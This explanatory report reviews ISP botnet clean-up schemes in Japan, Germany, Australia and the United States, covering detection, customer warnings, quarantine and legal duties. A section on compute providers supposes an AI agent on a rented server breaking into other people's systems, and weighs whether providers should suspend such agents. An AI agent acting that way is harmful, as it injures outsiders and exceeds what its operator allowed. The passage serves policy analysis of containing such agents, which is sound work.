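# Internet providers' botnet clean-up schemes and the duty of compute providers to quarantine harmful AI agents

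## Botnets, and why governments turned to internet providers

In a botnet clean-up scheme, internet service providers (ISPs) look for customers whose devices criminals have taken over, warn those customers, and sometimes restrict their connections until the devices are clean. Japan, Germany, Australia and the United States tried such schemes from the mid-2000s onwards, some with government backing and some under voluntary codes. Their record is newly relevant because companies that rent out computing power now host AI systems that act largely on their own and occasionally harm outsiders.

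### How a device becomes a bot

A bot is a device that malicious software (malware) lets an outsider control, usually without the owner knowing, and a botnet is a group of bots under one controller. A botnet differs from other large networks of cooperating machines because the devices' owners have not consented to take part. The *Botnet Mitigation Toolkit* from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU, 2008) contrasts botnets with SETI@home, whose volunteers chose to lend their spare computing power to a search for extraterrestrial signals. Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan (2012) make a similar distinction in *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks*. They use "bot" for the program rather than the device, and they set aside "good" bots that do useful and lawful work in games or chat channels, which they think an ISP has no reason to monitor.

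Malware gets onto devices through unpatched software, weak passwords, malicious websites or trickery. Sometimes the owner's only mistake is leaving a factory password unchanged. Mirai infects cameras, routers and similar household devices, and each infected device probes addresses across the internet for others it can log in to. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced its growth to a peak of 600,000 infections and its attacks on several prominent targets in late 2016.

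In two cases from 2026, the owner was even less to blame. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet infected millions of Android TV boxes through a weakness in "residential proxy" services, which rent out household internet connections to strangers. In the case of the XCPE botnet, Google and other investigators concluded that the manufacturer itself was responsible for the malware on more than 1.3 million TV boxes. The malware loaded as soon as the buyer first switched the box on.

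The operator of a botnet can use it or hire it out. ITU distinguished malware authors, the "botherders" who run the network, and the clients who pay for a particular job. Botnets are commonly used to send spam. In October 2007, only about 3,000 bots sent spam promoting a US presidential candidate to some 162 million email addresses in three days (his campaign denied any involvement). Botnets are also commonly used for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of bots flood a website or network with traffic until it stops responding.

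### Why seizing the command servers is not enough

The controller needs a channel for giving orders. Early bots often connected to a chat server and waited for instructions, so defenders could easily stop them by finding the server and shutting it down. Controllers then moved to ordinary web traffic, encryption and peer-to-peer designs in which the bots pass commands among themselves. Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003, used a peer-to-peer design. Each infected machine kept a list of "super peers", publicly reachable machines that relayed messages, so there was no central server to seize.

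Police can still do a lot to disrupt the channel between a botnet's controller and the infected devices. In March 2026, investigators seized internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure behind four botnets, including Kimwolf, that had together infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Such a seizure cuts the channel, but it does not remove the malware from the devices or repair the weakness that let it in.

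Botnet controllers also adapt. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reported that a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February and looked up its control addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. In describing its action against the proxy network NetNut, Google observed that operators who lose part of their botnet start buying capacity from competitors.

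The Sality operation of August 2026 went further but still left the machines infected. The security company CrowdStrike fed false entries into the lists of super peers, which cut more than 15,000 computers off from one another and from the operator. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, notes that these computers could no longer receive commands or download new malware. But a director of the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, warned that they could still give attackers a foothold inside organisations, and the operator remained at large. To find the owners, who were typically unaware of the infection, Shadowserver turned to ISPs and national computer-security response teams, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

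Such an operation leaves defenders with a list of internet addresses. The list often comes from a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives the connections bots make to their controller and records the address of each bot. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues point out in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* that a machine found this way really is infected, but that the data cover only one botnet out of hundreds. Spam traps and decoy devices detect many kinds of bots by their behaviour, but they produce some false positives, meaning harmless customers or programs wrongly identified as harmful. Neither method gives defenders a customer's name or telephone number.

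### Harm to strangers

*Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues, 2012) treats malware as a textbook case of a negative externality, which is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. An infected computer often works much as before. Its owner may be at risk of theft, as Livingood and colleagues stress, but other people receive the spam or suffer the attacks. Some victims of the four botnets disrupted in March 2026 reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and repair costs. Owners who consider only the harm to themselves will spend too little on security, and nobody pays them to spend more, so more machines are infected than is best for society as a whole.

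The ISP has little reason to step in. Notifying customers costs money, and the customers then telephone for help. Hofmeyr and colleagues cite one medium-sized ISP that spent 1–2% of its total revenue on security-related support calls. Infections also harm the ISP directly, although Hofmeyr and colleagues write that it is "definitely not directly harmed" by them. Spam uses up its network capacity and staff time and damages the reputation of its addresses. If other networks then blacklist those addresses, more customers call to complain. Outgoing attack traffic can also cause problems. SC Media's coverage of the Aisuru botnet quoted an engineer who had seen 500 gigabits of it cross Comcast's network, which he said was enough to congest other services. These harms give the ISP some incentive to act, but it is weak next to the cost of a large clean-up that would mostly benefit strangers.

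The ISP also did not cause the infection. Van Eeten and colleagues write that ISPs should not necessarily reduce the threat just because they can, since "they are not the source of the externality" and would bear substantial costs in dealing with it. The same paper, however, describes a 2008 proposal by Anderson and others to make ISPs rather than consumers liable for infected machines, with statutory damages for ISPs that were slow to respond to removal requests.

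The case for involving ISPs is therefore based on their position, not on any fault of theirs. A customer's traffic must pass through the ISP. When a sinkhole records an address, only the ISP can link it to a customer, and it already has a way to contact that customer. The OECD's *Proactive Policy Measures by Internet Service Providers against Botnets* gives essentially this reason, citing ISPs' ownership of the physical networks and their direct dealings with consumers.

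*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes three obstacles to cleaning up household devices: outsiders cannot identify the owner, there is no established way to reach the owner, and it is not quite clear what the owner should be told to do. An ISP can identify and contact its customers, which removes the first two obstacles. The third remains because the ISP often cannot tell which device in the house is infected.

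### Were the infected machines really in ISP networks?

Turning to ISPs would achieve little if most bots were elsewhere, such as in university networks or on rented servers. Van Eeten and colleagues checked where the bots were by using a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses had never been published or used, so practically everything sent to it was spam. Between 2005 and 2008, about 138 million IP addresses connected to it. Estimates at the time attributed 80 to 90% of spam to botnets, so an IP address that sent spam was a fair sign of an infected machine. The researchers matched the IP addresses to ISPs and found that 200 leading ISPs in 40 countries accounted for 63–69% of the world total.

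More surprisingly, ten ISPs accounted for around 30% of all the addresses and fifty for more than half, when estimates of the number of ISPs ranged from 4,000 to 100,000. A government could therefore hope to gather the relevant companies in one room. The share of sources in ISP networks varied by country. It was over 96% in Israel, Turkey and Italy but about 42% in Canada, perhaps because Canada has a large hosting industry.

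For household devices, the evidence comes from the Mirai botnet. From January 2016 to April 2018, Çetin and colleagues monitored a "darknet", a set of about 300,000 unused internet addresses. Mirai's probes are recognisable because their sequence number, which should be random, equals the address they target. More than 96 million addresses sent such probes. Of those the researchers classified by network type, 87.61% belonged to broadband ISPs, 7.65% to mobile providers and 0.22% to hosting companies.

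These are shares of addresses, not devices, and the difference seems large, since the data include 96 million addresses while Mirai peaked at 600,000 infections. A home connection whose address changes every few days is counted repeatedly, while a server that keeps its address is counted once, so the broadband share is probably too high. The published categories also add up to only about 90 million addresses. If none of the missing six million belonged to broadband ISPs, the broadband share would fall to 82%. Neither correction would come close to eliminating the 400-to-1 gap between broadband and hosting. The pattern has lasted, at least in the United States. In October 2025, Krebs on Security reported that Aisuru was drawing most of its firepower from devices on American ISPs such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon.

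The best early evidence that ISPs could do something useful about botnets, which their location alone does not prove, was how much infection levels varied between companies. Van Eeten and colleagues found that the number of infected machines differed by two orders of magnitude between ISPs of similar size, and at least tenfold between such ISPs within the United States and within Germany. They inferred that ISPs have real discretion over how they deal with bots. This inference is reasonable, though differences among customers could explain part of the gap.

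Hofmeyr and colleagues simulated the internet and found that action by the largest 0.2% of networks did more good than action by 30% of networks picked at random. However, when only the largest networks acted in the simulation, filtering out malicious traffic worked better than trying to disinfect customers' machines, which gives some support to sceptics of clean-up.

### The five steps

Clean-up schemes follow a common chain, although many ISPs stop after the third step.

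1. Detect. A sinkhole or other sensor records malicious activity, and the ISP receives the addresses in an abuse feed, a regular list of addresses seen behaving maliciously.
2. Identify the customer. The ISP matches the address to a subscriber.
3. Notify. The ISP tells the customer about the infection and how to remove it.
4. Restrict. The ISP puts the connection in quarantine so that it cannot harm others while the customer fixes the cause. ISPs do this with a "walled garden", in which the customer reaches only a notice and a short list of permitted sites.
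5. Restore. The ISP lifts the restriction.

Remediation means removing the infection or otherwise ending the harmful behaviour. It is not on the list because it is mostly the customer's job and the chain can be completed without it. At the European ISP that Çetin and colleagues studied, customers could usually leave quarantine by filling in a form about what they had done to fix the problem, and the ISP released everyone after 30 days regardless.

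In the early years, clean-up efforts failed mostly at the first step, which was finding out which customers were infected. A survey cited by Hofmeyr and colleagues found that Dutch ISPs notified or quarantined only about 10% of infected customers. The ISPs said they notified every infected customer they knew of, and both could be true because each ISP's list was incomplete. Van Eeten and colleagues give the example of an ISP with over four million customers that contacted around 1,000 of them a month. If even 1% were infected, it would have had 40,000 infected machines on its network at any one time.

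Livingood and colleagues recommend combining several sources before concluding that a machine is infected, since customers lose trust in an ISP that is often wrong. They acknowledge that this takes time, and that the bot may do damage while the ISP is checking, so they advise ISPs to tell the customer when in doubt. That is sound advice for a notice, which gives a customer whose machine is not infected a few minutes' worry, but it is harder to apply to cutting off someone's connection.

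### The same question for compute providers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using accounts, with little step-by-step direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and holds the account it runs on. A compute provider is a company that rents out servers or AI chips, including cloud and hosting companies. Compute providers are already involved in fighting botnets. The warrants of March 2026 covered virtual servers, and the U.S. Department of Justice thanked Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean, Google and Oracle, among others, for their help.

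If an agent on a rented server starts breaking into other people's systems, the compute provider stands between the source of the harm and its victims, much as the ISP did. It holds the operator's account and can stop the machine. It also did not create the harm, and it would bear the cost of protecting people who are not its customers. This is an argument by analogy, and the botnet data cannot establish it, especially a survey of infections in which hosting networks made up 0.22%. The analogy is weakest on consent. The owner of an infected TV box never asked for the malware and loses nothing when it is removed, but an operator started the agent on purpose and may depend on its work, so a mistaken suspension (stopping the agent or account in a way that can be reversed) could seriously harm the operator. The ISPs' experience may help to determine whether a compute provider's position still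 gives it a duty to suspend, and on how much evidence.

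## Government-backed schemes in Japan and Germany

Japan and Germany both began by warning infected customers and helping them clean their machines. Japan has the longer record, with three successive schemes since 2006, and has published enough figures to compare the schemes' work with changes in infections.

### The Cyber Clean Center

Japan's communications and economy ministries jointly ran the Cyber Clean Center from fiscal 2006 to fiscal 2010 (the Japanese fiscal year starts in April). According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' slides on the project, *「サイバークリーンセンター（CCC）」におけるボットウイルス対策について* (2011), 76 ISPs took part, serving about 80% of the country's broadband users.

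Detection started with honeypots, trap machines that look like easy targets. When a bot tried to infect one, the centre recorded the bot's address and kept a copy of the malware. The ISP responsible for the address matched it to a customer and sent a notice that explained the infection and directed the customer to the centre's website, which offered a free removal tool and advice such as running Windows Update. A tracking system then recorded whether the customer had acted. According to the communications ministry's *行政事業レビューシート*, a budget review, that ministry caught the malware and the economy ministry had the removal software written.

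Honeypots of this kind mostly catch malware that spreads by itself from machine to machine, so they could easily miss a customer whose computer was infected through a website or an email attachment.

Between December 2006 and January 2010, the centre collected 15 million malware samples, including 28,000 previously unknown kinds. ISPs sent 470,000 notices, and people downloaded the removal tool 1.15 million times. Most warned users did not download the tool in any year, though the share who did rose from 30% in fiscal 2007 and 2008 to 35% in 2009 and 45% in 2010. The share who at least visited the website rose faster, from 36% to 71%. The ministry credits the improvement partly to sending notices by post.

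The ministry's slides also give a much smaller download total of 25,056 up to July 2010, which must be a subset of the 1.15 million and presumably covers the warned users. If so, about 98% of the downloads came from people no ISP had warned, many of whom may have had no infection. Dividing each year's downloads by that year's download rate suggests that the 470,000 notices went to roughly 77,000 people, or about six notices each. These are inferences from the published figures, but they show why neither the notices nor the total downloads can be used as a count of machines cleaned.

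The communications ministry's post-project evaluation, *平成 23 年度事後事業評価書* (2011), puts the total cost at 3,640 million yen over five years, with annual spending falling from 871 million in the first year to 546 million in the last. The total appears to cover only that ministry's share, not the economy ministry's removal tool. In fiscal 2009 most of the money went to NTT Communications, which built and ran the systems (371 million yen), and to the Japan Data Communications Association, which operated the notification system (192 million). The ministry's list of recipients for that year includes no payments to the participating ISPs for sending notices or answering customers' calls. Spending up to January 2010 was roughly 6,400 yen per notice, though it also paid for malware analysis.

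### Did infections fall in Japan?

The communications ministry estimated that 2–2.5% of Japan's broadband users had bot-infected computers in 2005, or 400,000 to 500,000 out of 20 million. Its estimate fell to 1% by 2008 and 0.6% by 2010, or 190,000 out of 31.7 million. These figures are estimates of infections themselves, and they show a large fall even though the number of users grew by more than half.

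It is harder to say whether the centre caused the fall. The estimated number of infected users dropped by 210,000 to 310,000, but warned users seem to have downloaded the tool only about 25,000 times. If the centre caused most of the decline, much of its effect must have come from something other than these downloads. Some warned customers may have used other software, and unwarned people could download the tool from the website. The centre also sent the new malware it caught, an average of 25 kinds a day, to antivirus companies, whose products then protected people who had never heard of the scheme. But people also replaced old computers and installed updates during those five years, and they would have done some of that without the centre.

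In its evaluation, the ministry took the falling infection rate as confirmation that the project worked. According to its slides, a 2009 Microsoft security report also named the centre as a reason for Japan's low infection rate. These judgements are plausible, but separating the centre's effect from the general trend would require a comparison with countries that had no such scheme.

The project nevertheless gained a good reputation abroad. The ITU listed it as a best practice in a December 2010 supplement, and German officials studied it before designing their own scheme. At home, the evaluation recommended that the private sector take over detection and notification.

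### ACTIVE: many detections, few warnings

Japan's next scheme, ACTIVE (Advanced Cyber Threats response InitiatiVE), began reporting results in November 2013. For prevention, it gave ISPs the addresses of websites that carried malware, and the ISPs warned customers who tried to open them, whether or not their machines were infected. For removal, it asked ISPs to identify and warn customers whose machines were already infected.

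Four of ACTIVE's monthly reports show how differently the counts moved: *2013年11月 マルウェア感染防止の取り組み実績* (2013), *2016年１月 マルウェア感染防止活動実績* (2016), *Report on action for the prevention of malware infection May 2017* (2017) and *Report on action for the prevention of malware infection January 2018* (2018).

| Month | Prevention: warnings about malicious websites | Removal: requests to identify a user | Removal: users warned |
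|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2013 | 530 | 591 | 144 |
| January 2016 | 6 | 4,940 | 77 |
| May 2017 | 8,105 | 232,001 | 35 |
| January 2018 | 2,210 | 13,752 | 37 |

Requests to identify users rose almost four-hundredfold between the first month and May 2017, while the number of users warned fell by three-quarters. By January 2018, ISPs had received 792,534 requests and warned 2,922 users, or one for every 271 requests. Many requests probably concerned the same machine at different times, so fewer people went unwarned than that ratio suggests. Even so, the scheme was clearly no longer limited by poor detection, the main weakness of the early Dutch efforts.

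An operation against Vawtrak, malware that targeted online banking, raises the same doubt. Tokyo's police found about 44,000 infected machines in Japan. The communications ministry's *インターネットバンキングに係るマルウェアへの感染者に対する注意喚起の実施について* describes how ACTIVE gave the data to ISPs so that they could warn the owners. Yet by February 2018 ACTIVE had counted only 2,966 warned users in total. Either few of the owners received a warning, or ACTIVE left the operation out of that total.

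In February 2016 ACTIVE began giving ISPs a list of botnet command servers, and the ISPs blocked connections to them. This measure did not depend on customers removing the malware. According to ACTIVE, it applied to customers who had agreed in advance to receive warnings. When a blocked connection revealed an infection, the ISP sent the customer a link to removal instructions.

ACTIVE's *Activity Report 2018-2* (2018) reports 502 million blocked connections in the first two years. This figure shows that the block was in use, but it is a poor measure of how many machines were infected, because one bot can try to reach its controller thousands of times. In January 2018, the blocking programme led ISPs to issue 344,704 alerts, compared with 37 users warned through the removal programme.

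### NOTICE and the search for weak passwords

The Mirai attacks of 2016 shifted the Japanese government's attention from computers to household devices. NOTICE (National Operation Towards IoT Clean Environment), which started on 20 February 2019, also allowed earlier intervention, because its main survey looks for devices that malware could easily take over, whether or not they are already infected.

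The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute, carries out the survey. Eto and Kasama (2025), in *NOTICE プロジェクトの 5 年間の成果と新たな歩み*, a review of the first five years, set out the procedure:

1. NICT scans the addresses of participating ISPs to see which respond.
2. It requests a page or greeting from each responding device, which often reveals the model and whether it asks for a password.
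3. It tries to log in with common combinations of username and password, about 600 of them in the later surveys.
4. If a login succeeds, it sends the address and the time to the ISP, which identifies and warns the customer.

Logging in to a stranger's device with a guessed password would ordinarily count as unauthorised access, so NICT needed a law to permit it. Parliament amended the Telecommunications Business Act and the act that governs NICT in May 2018, and the changes took effect on 1 November. They allowed the logins for about five years, until March 2024, under a plan that the communications minister had to approve. According to the ministry's *NOTICEの実施状況及び実施計画の変更について* (2020), the permission covered only passwords that earlier attacks had used, such as "admin1234", and ones made entirely of repeated or consecutive characters, such as "11111111".

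The survey covered many addresses but at first produced few warnings. By January 2020, NOTICE covered about 110 million addresses at 41 ISPs, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Implementation Status of Alerting Users of Vulnerable IoT Devices and IoT Devices* (2020). About 111,000 addresses offered a login prompt in the latest round, but NICT had found only 1,328 cases across all rounds where a guessed password worked. The ministry's next release under the same title, from May 2020, listed 2,249 cases and 50 ISPs. The ministry saw no major overall change because new vulnerable devices kept appearing as owners fixed old ones.

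Eto and Kasama report better results for later years. For Telnet and SSH, two systems for controlling a device remotely, the number of vulnerable addresses fell by about 32%, from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023. They add that owners probably fixed more devices than this drop suggests, because newly connected vulnerable devices added to the count.

However, the 32% fall looks larger because it is measured from the peak in December 2020, by which time NICT had made its search more thorough. The monthly count was only around 300 in early 2020, and the 2023 figure is more than four times that, almost certainly because NICT was searching harder. At about 1,400 a month, Telnet and SSH would also account for only about a quarter of the 61,845 notifications NICT sent ISPs in fiscal 2023. The rest came mainly from devices with a web login page, which NICT had started testing in fiscal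 2021. The fall is fair evidence that one group of vulnerable devices shrank, but it does not measure infections.

### The 2024 redesign and what came after

A second amendment, passed in December 2023, removed the time limit on the password tests. From April 2024, it also required NICT to find devices that had known flaws in their firmware (built-in software) or were already infected with malware. To find firmware flaws, NICT identifies a device's model from its responses and checks that model against a database of known flaws, without attacking the device. The redesign also involved manufacturers more closely in the scheme.

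*IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (Eto, 2025) reports that in April 2025, NICT found 14,667 addresses with a weak password and 4,119 with a high-risk firmware flaw among 125 million addresses. On the worst day of the month, it detected 1,011 infected addresses. The weak-password count is about ten times the count for December 2023, but the earlier count left out web logins, so the two do not show a trend.

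Eto says surveys and notices clearly have some effect, because the number of vulnerable devices falls significantly after them. But he finds that the decline levels off after a while. Old equipment explains part of this. Between 83% and 96% of the devices with weak passwords had gone on sale by 2019, before new security rules for such devices took effect. More than 40% were models over ten years old, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2025).

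The largest falls came where one company could fix or shield many devices at once:

- In 2022 NICT found more than 4,000 routers with guessable passwords at a single ISP. The ISP had supplied the routers itself, and it installed corrected firmware within about two months.
- An ISP serving apartment buildings blocked outside access to a vulnerable wall-mounted router. The number NICT could see fell from 13,939 in May 2024 to 1,295 in June.
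- A Japanese manufacturer released a firmware update for a home router while NOTICE sent warnings about it. The average number of infected routers trying to spread malware fell from 6,000 to 2,000.
- NICT traced some vulnerable flow meters to the company that had installed them. The company dealt with them, and the count reached zero by March 2024.

The home router offers the best evidence in NOTICE that infections fell, because NICT measured attack traffic as well as counting vulnerable devices. It doesn't show how much the warnings contributed, because the update arrived at the same time. In the apartment buildings, residents did not need to do anything. *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima, 2026) gives a longer data series for the same router. The ISP's block dealt with most of the devices, but after the sudden drop the number barely changed for a long time.

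Takashima also describes a test that helps explain why warnings to individuals achieve so little. Researchers at NICT set up a mock living room with a router and a camera and watched how participants treated a NOTICE email in an inbox. About nine in ten missed the warning or dismissed it. Only 5% said the notice had caught their attention. Of the others, 53% had not seen it, and 89% of those who had seen it took it for spam or thought it had nothing to do with them. When participants read the email, 83% judged it suspicious. Genuine security warnings look a lot like phishing messages, which also claim to come from a familiar company and ask the reader to act quickly.

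ISPs told NICT that business customers respond quickly but private customers are hard to reach. People do not believe that a device in their home is vulnerable, and they cannot act if the notice does not identify it. A notice is also not useful if no fix exists for the device.

By December 2025, 96 ISPs and ten device manufacturers had joined NOTICE. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications requested 1,150 million yen for it in fiscal 2022 and 1,584 million in fiscal 2025, both more than the earlier Cyber Clean Center's average of 728 million a year.

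NOTICE counts only devices infected with Mirai. *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, found that traffic with Mirai's characteristics fell from about 70% to 30% of the scans it observed from Japan on the Telnet port during the year to March 2026. The remaining scans also came from compromised devices, many of them video recorders. NICT reported a similar shift worldwide in 2025. A fall in NOTICE's infection count in this period could therefore mean that other malware had displaced Mirai, rather than that owners had cleaned their devices.

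The Japanese government widened its effort again in July 2026, when the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the National Police Agency set up an alliance against residential proxies, the kind of service through which Kimwolf spread. The two agencies' *Promoting Public-Private Collaboration to Counter Cyberattacks That Abuse Household IoT Devices* (2026) linked such proxies to about 3 billion yen of losses from fraudulent online bank transfers in 2024.

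### Germany's advice centre

In July 2010, Germany was the world's fourth-largest source of spam, with 6.11% of the total, while Japan was 49th with 0.31%. Herzig (2011) presented these figures in *Starting the German Anti-Botnet Initiative* for the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the government's cybersecurity agency. The German initiative's first goal was to get the country out of the ten worst botnet countries.

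The ISP 1&1 proposed the idea to eco, the association of the German internet industry, in June 2009. The government announced it that December, and the Anti-Botnet Advisory Centre opened on 15 September 2010 with the website botfrei.de ("bot-free"). The interior ministry provided 2 million euros in start-up funding. Herzig described this as money for the first year, after which eco guaranteed at least one more year without further government funding. A caption in DW's *Botnet protection* (2010) describes the 2 million euros as an annual budget, which is hard to reconcile with Herzig's account.

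Herzig said state funding was necessary because previous initiatives had failed. They failed because German ISPs competed fiercely, feared annoying their customers and could not handle the extra support calls. A shared call centre solved the support problem and made the other two less serious, since an ISP that sent warnings no longer had to deal with every confused customer itself.

In *Can we earn money with botnets?*, Kraft (2010), who worked on abuse at the ISP 1&1, described its procedure. The ISP sorted complaints by customer and type of infection and scored them by how much it trusted the source. Thresholds determined when and how to contact the customer. The ISP emailed or telephoned the customer with first instructions, a referral to botfrei.de and a free voucher for further help. The website offered "DE-Cleaner" programs, which antivirus companies supplied without charge. Customers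 who still could not remove the malware could take their voucher, in effect an anonymous ticket, to the call centre.

The ISPs themselves supplied the information behind those complaints. They ran honeypots and spam traps and reported infected addresses directly to one another, with no central clearing house, because they preferred to deal with people they trusted. The existing standard format for abuse reports handled only spam, so eco and the BSI extended it. Each ISP decided what to do with a report and whether to notify the customer. Herzig's slides rule out blocking users as a standard measure ("No general blocking of users!").

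The scheme let each ISP decide whether to impose restrictions and relied on customers wanting help. Kraft was not optimistic that they would, writing that customers wondered whether the email really came from their ISP or was a sales pitch. NICT's participants had similar doubts fifteen years later. Kraft also recorded the objection that banks gained more from clean machines than ISPs did, which is part of the wider dispute over who should pay.

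eco's *botfrei.de Will Move Ahead with New Partner* (2018) gives the scheme's later history. The ministry's funding ended in 2013, and eco continued the service at its own expense, although the same announcement elsewhere dates eco's payments from 2015. In December 2018 eco handed the project and all its assets to eyeo, the company behind the advertising blocker Adblock Plus. The website then had more than 70,000 downloads a month.

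According to eco, Germany left the top ten within two years of the launch, but the announcement does not name the ranking, and a country's rank can improve because others get worse. Anyone could download the tools, so neither the 70,000 downloads in Germany nor the Cyber Clean Center's 1.15 million show how many warned customers removed an infection.

### From voluntary help to legal duty

At first, German ISPs could avoid having to warn customers by staying out of the scheme. From July 2015, the IT Security Act required a provider that became aware of disruptions coming from a customer's system to notify the customer, if it knew their identity, and where reasonable point out ways to find and remove the cause. The current duties are in section 169 of the Telecommunications Act. According to the German government's notes to a 2026 bill, telecommunications providers must also pass on to their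 customers the BSI's information about specific threats.

The duty to notify applies only to infections an ISP knows about, and does not require it to search for them. An ISP that receives few reports will therefore have few customers to notify. The BSI's warnings partly make up for this, because ISPs learn of infections from them without having to search.

The BSI can also order providers to act on traffic. It used this power in December 2024 against BadBox, malware that came preinstalled on up to 30,000 digital picture frames, media players and similar devices in Germany. Paganini (2024), in *German agency BSI sinkholed a botnet of 30,000 devices infected with BadBox*, reports that the agency instructed all ISPs with more than 100,000 subscribers to help redirect the devices' traffic from the criminals' servers to a sinkhole. The legal basis was section 7c of the BSI Act, according to the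 agency's statement in it-daily's *BadBox malware*.

The redirection cut the link between the malware and its controllers even if the owners did nothing. It was also much narrower than a walled garden, because it blocked connections only to particular servers and left the rest of the household's internet access alone. ISPs usually notified the owners as well, using the addresses of the infected devices. The notices could not be very specific, because sellers often offered identical products under different names and the BSI therefore could not publish a list of models to look for. As with the police operations against botnets, the malware stayed on the devices, so the figure of 30,000 refers to devices cut off from their controllers, not devices cleaned.

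The revised BSI Act moved the agency's powers over telecommunications providers to section 16. In a submission to parliament, the BSI objected that these powers still covered only providers with more than 100,000 customers, which left out regional ISPs. A replacement text for section 16, printed by the Bundestag, sets no minimum provider size in its opening provision. Under this text, to avert significant dangers, the BSI may order a provider of public telecommunications services to take measures listed in section 169 or to send affected systems technical commands that remove specifically named malware. The provider must be technically able to comply, and the cost must be reasonable for it.

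Sending a removal command goes much further than redirecting traffic because it changes the customer's device. It could remove infections that often remain after customers are notified, but an error could damage the equipment of someone who never agreed to the procedure. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, objected that sections 16 and 16a of the government's bill reach deep into technical operations. It wants state intervention to remain a last resort, with clear procedures and control by the courts.

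The 2026 bill would also extend the duty to notify from telecommunications companies to providers of digital services, which would have to tell users about disruptions and specific threats that come from their services. The Bundestag paper on the bill states that these providers would also have to pass on the BSI's warnings to their customers. The government argues that the existing duties leave gaps because they bind only telecommunications providers.

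## Voluntary codes in Australia and the United States

Australia and the United States relied on voluntary codes that ISPs drafted with officials and that left most decisions to each company. Australia's icode took effect in December 2010, and the American code of March 2012 borrowed from it. German law, by contrast, has required ISPs since 2015 to notify customers whose devices they know are infected.

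### Australia's daily infection reports

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the communications regulator, had been telling ISPs about infected customers for five years before the icode. It started the Australian Internet Security Initiative (AISI) in 2005 as a pilot with six ISPs, and the 2007 federal budget provided about A$4.7 million over four years to expand it. *Protecting the Integrity of the Internet*, a chapter of the 2010 report on cybercrime by the House of Representatives Standing Committee on Communications, describes the scheme. ACMA gathered IP addresses from sinkholes, spam traps and honeypots, some its own and others run by groups such as Shadowserver. Each day it sent every participating ISP a list of the addresses on its network that had shown bot-like activity in the previous 24 hours. By June 2009 it was reporting more than 10,000 infections a day.

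ISPs received ACMA's reports for free and could decide how to use them. Telstra, the largest ISP, compared them with other sources to remove false positives and then sent most customers an automated email. Dreamtilt, a small ISP in Queensland, gave customers seven days to clean their computers, after which it might put the connection on hold. Some ISPs did not notify customers at all. ACMA had no power to order a quarantine and did not track what happened after it sent a report, so nobody knew how many reports led to a computer being cleaned.

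ACMA also sent ISPs a weekly list of addresses that had appeared in the daily reports at least ten times in a fortnight. About a third of the ISPs it interviewed acted only on this list, according to the government's *icode Review* (2013), led by the Department of Broadband, Communications and the Digital Economy. The list was a poor filter because many ISPs regularly change their customers' addresses, so a machine could stay infected for months without any one address appearing often enough to be listed. ACMA estimated that the weekly list contained fewer than 5% of the separate infections in the daily reports. These ISPs probably missed less than 95% of infected machines, because changing addresses also inflated the daily count, but they must still have missed a large share. The department pointed out that ISPs could find the persistent cases using their records of which customer had which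 address, which they usually keep for weeks or months.

### What the icode required

The Internet Industry Association (IIA), the ISPs' trade body, developed the icode with the government. To comply, an ISP had to do at least one of the listed items under each of four headings:

- Education: for example, giving customers basic security advice.
- Detection: subscribing to ACMA's free reports was enough.
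- Action: the options ran from an email or telephone call to slowing the connection, resetting the customer's password so that they had to ring the helpdesk, or placing them in a walled garden.
- Reporting: telling the authorities about serious incidents.

An ISP could therefore comply without ever restricting an infected machine, or without notifying the customer if it chose another of the listed actions. Compliant ISPs could display a trustmark, which the IIA hoped would attract customers. It had little chance of doing so, since only 3% of the ISP customers surveyed for the 2013 review had heard of the icode.

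### The dispute over a compulsory code

The parliamentary committee had seen a draft of the icode and thought it "sets the bar too low", because an ISP could send one email and leave the machine online to infect others. The committee wanted ACMA to take charge of the drafting and register the code under the Telecommunications Act, which would let ACMA issue orders as a last resort. The registered code would require ISPs to tell customers about infections and have a clear policy of increasing restrictions, up to disconnection until the machine was clean. Customers would have to agree to install antivirus software and take reasonable steps to remove infections.

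The committee compared the internet to a public highway, on which an infected machine is a nuisance to everyone and the ISP controls the entrance. It also thought registration would reduce ISPs' legal risk when they acted. Telstra had told the committee that customers might sue if it disconnected them to stop an attack. Officials replied that ISPs might already be safe from such suits, because section 313 of the Telecommunications Act requires them to do their best to keep their networks from being used for crimes and protects what they do in good faith. The committee leaned towards this reading but asked the government to review the section because no court had settled the point.

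The IIA answered that a voluntary code would be more flexible and less of a burden, especially on small companies. By one estimate, more than a quarter of Australia's five or six hundred ISPs had annual turnover below A$3 million. The concern about small companies is fair, but ACMA's research suggested that some smaller ISPs responded more actively to its reports than some large ones. A senior official in the communications department defended the voluntary code mainly as the faster option, and said the government would have to consider firmer options if it failed.

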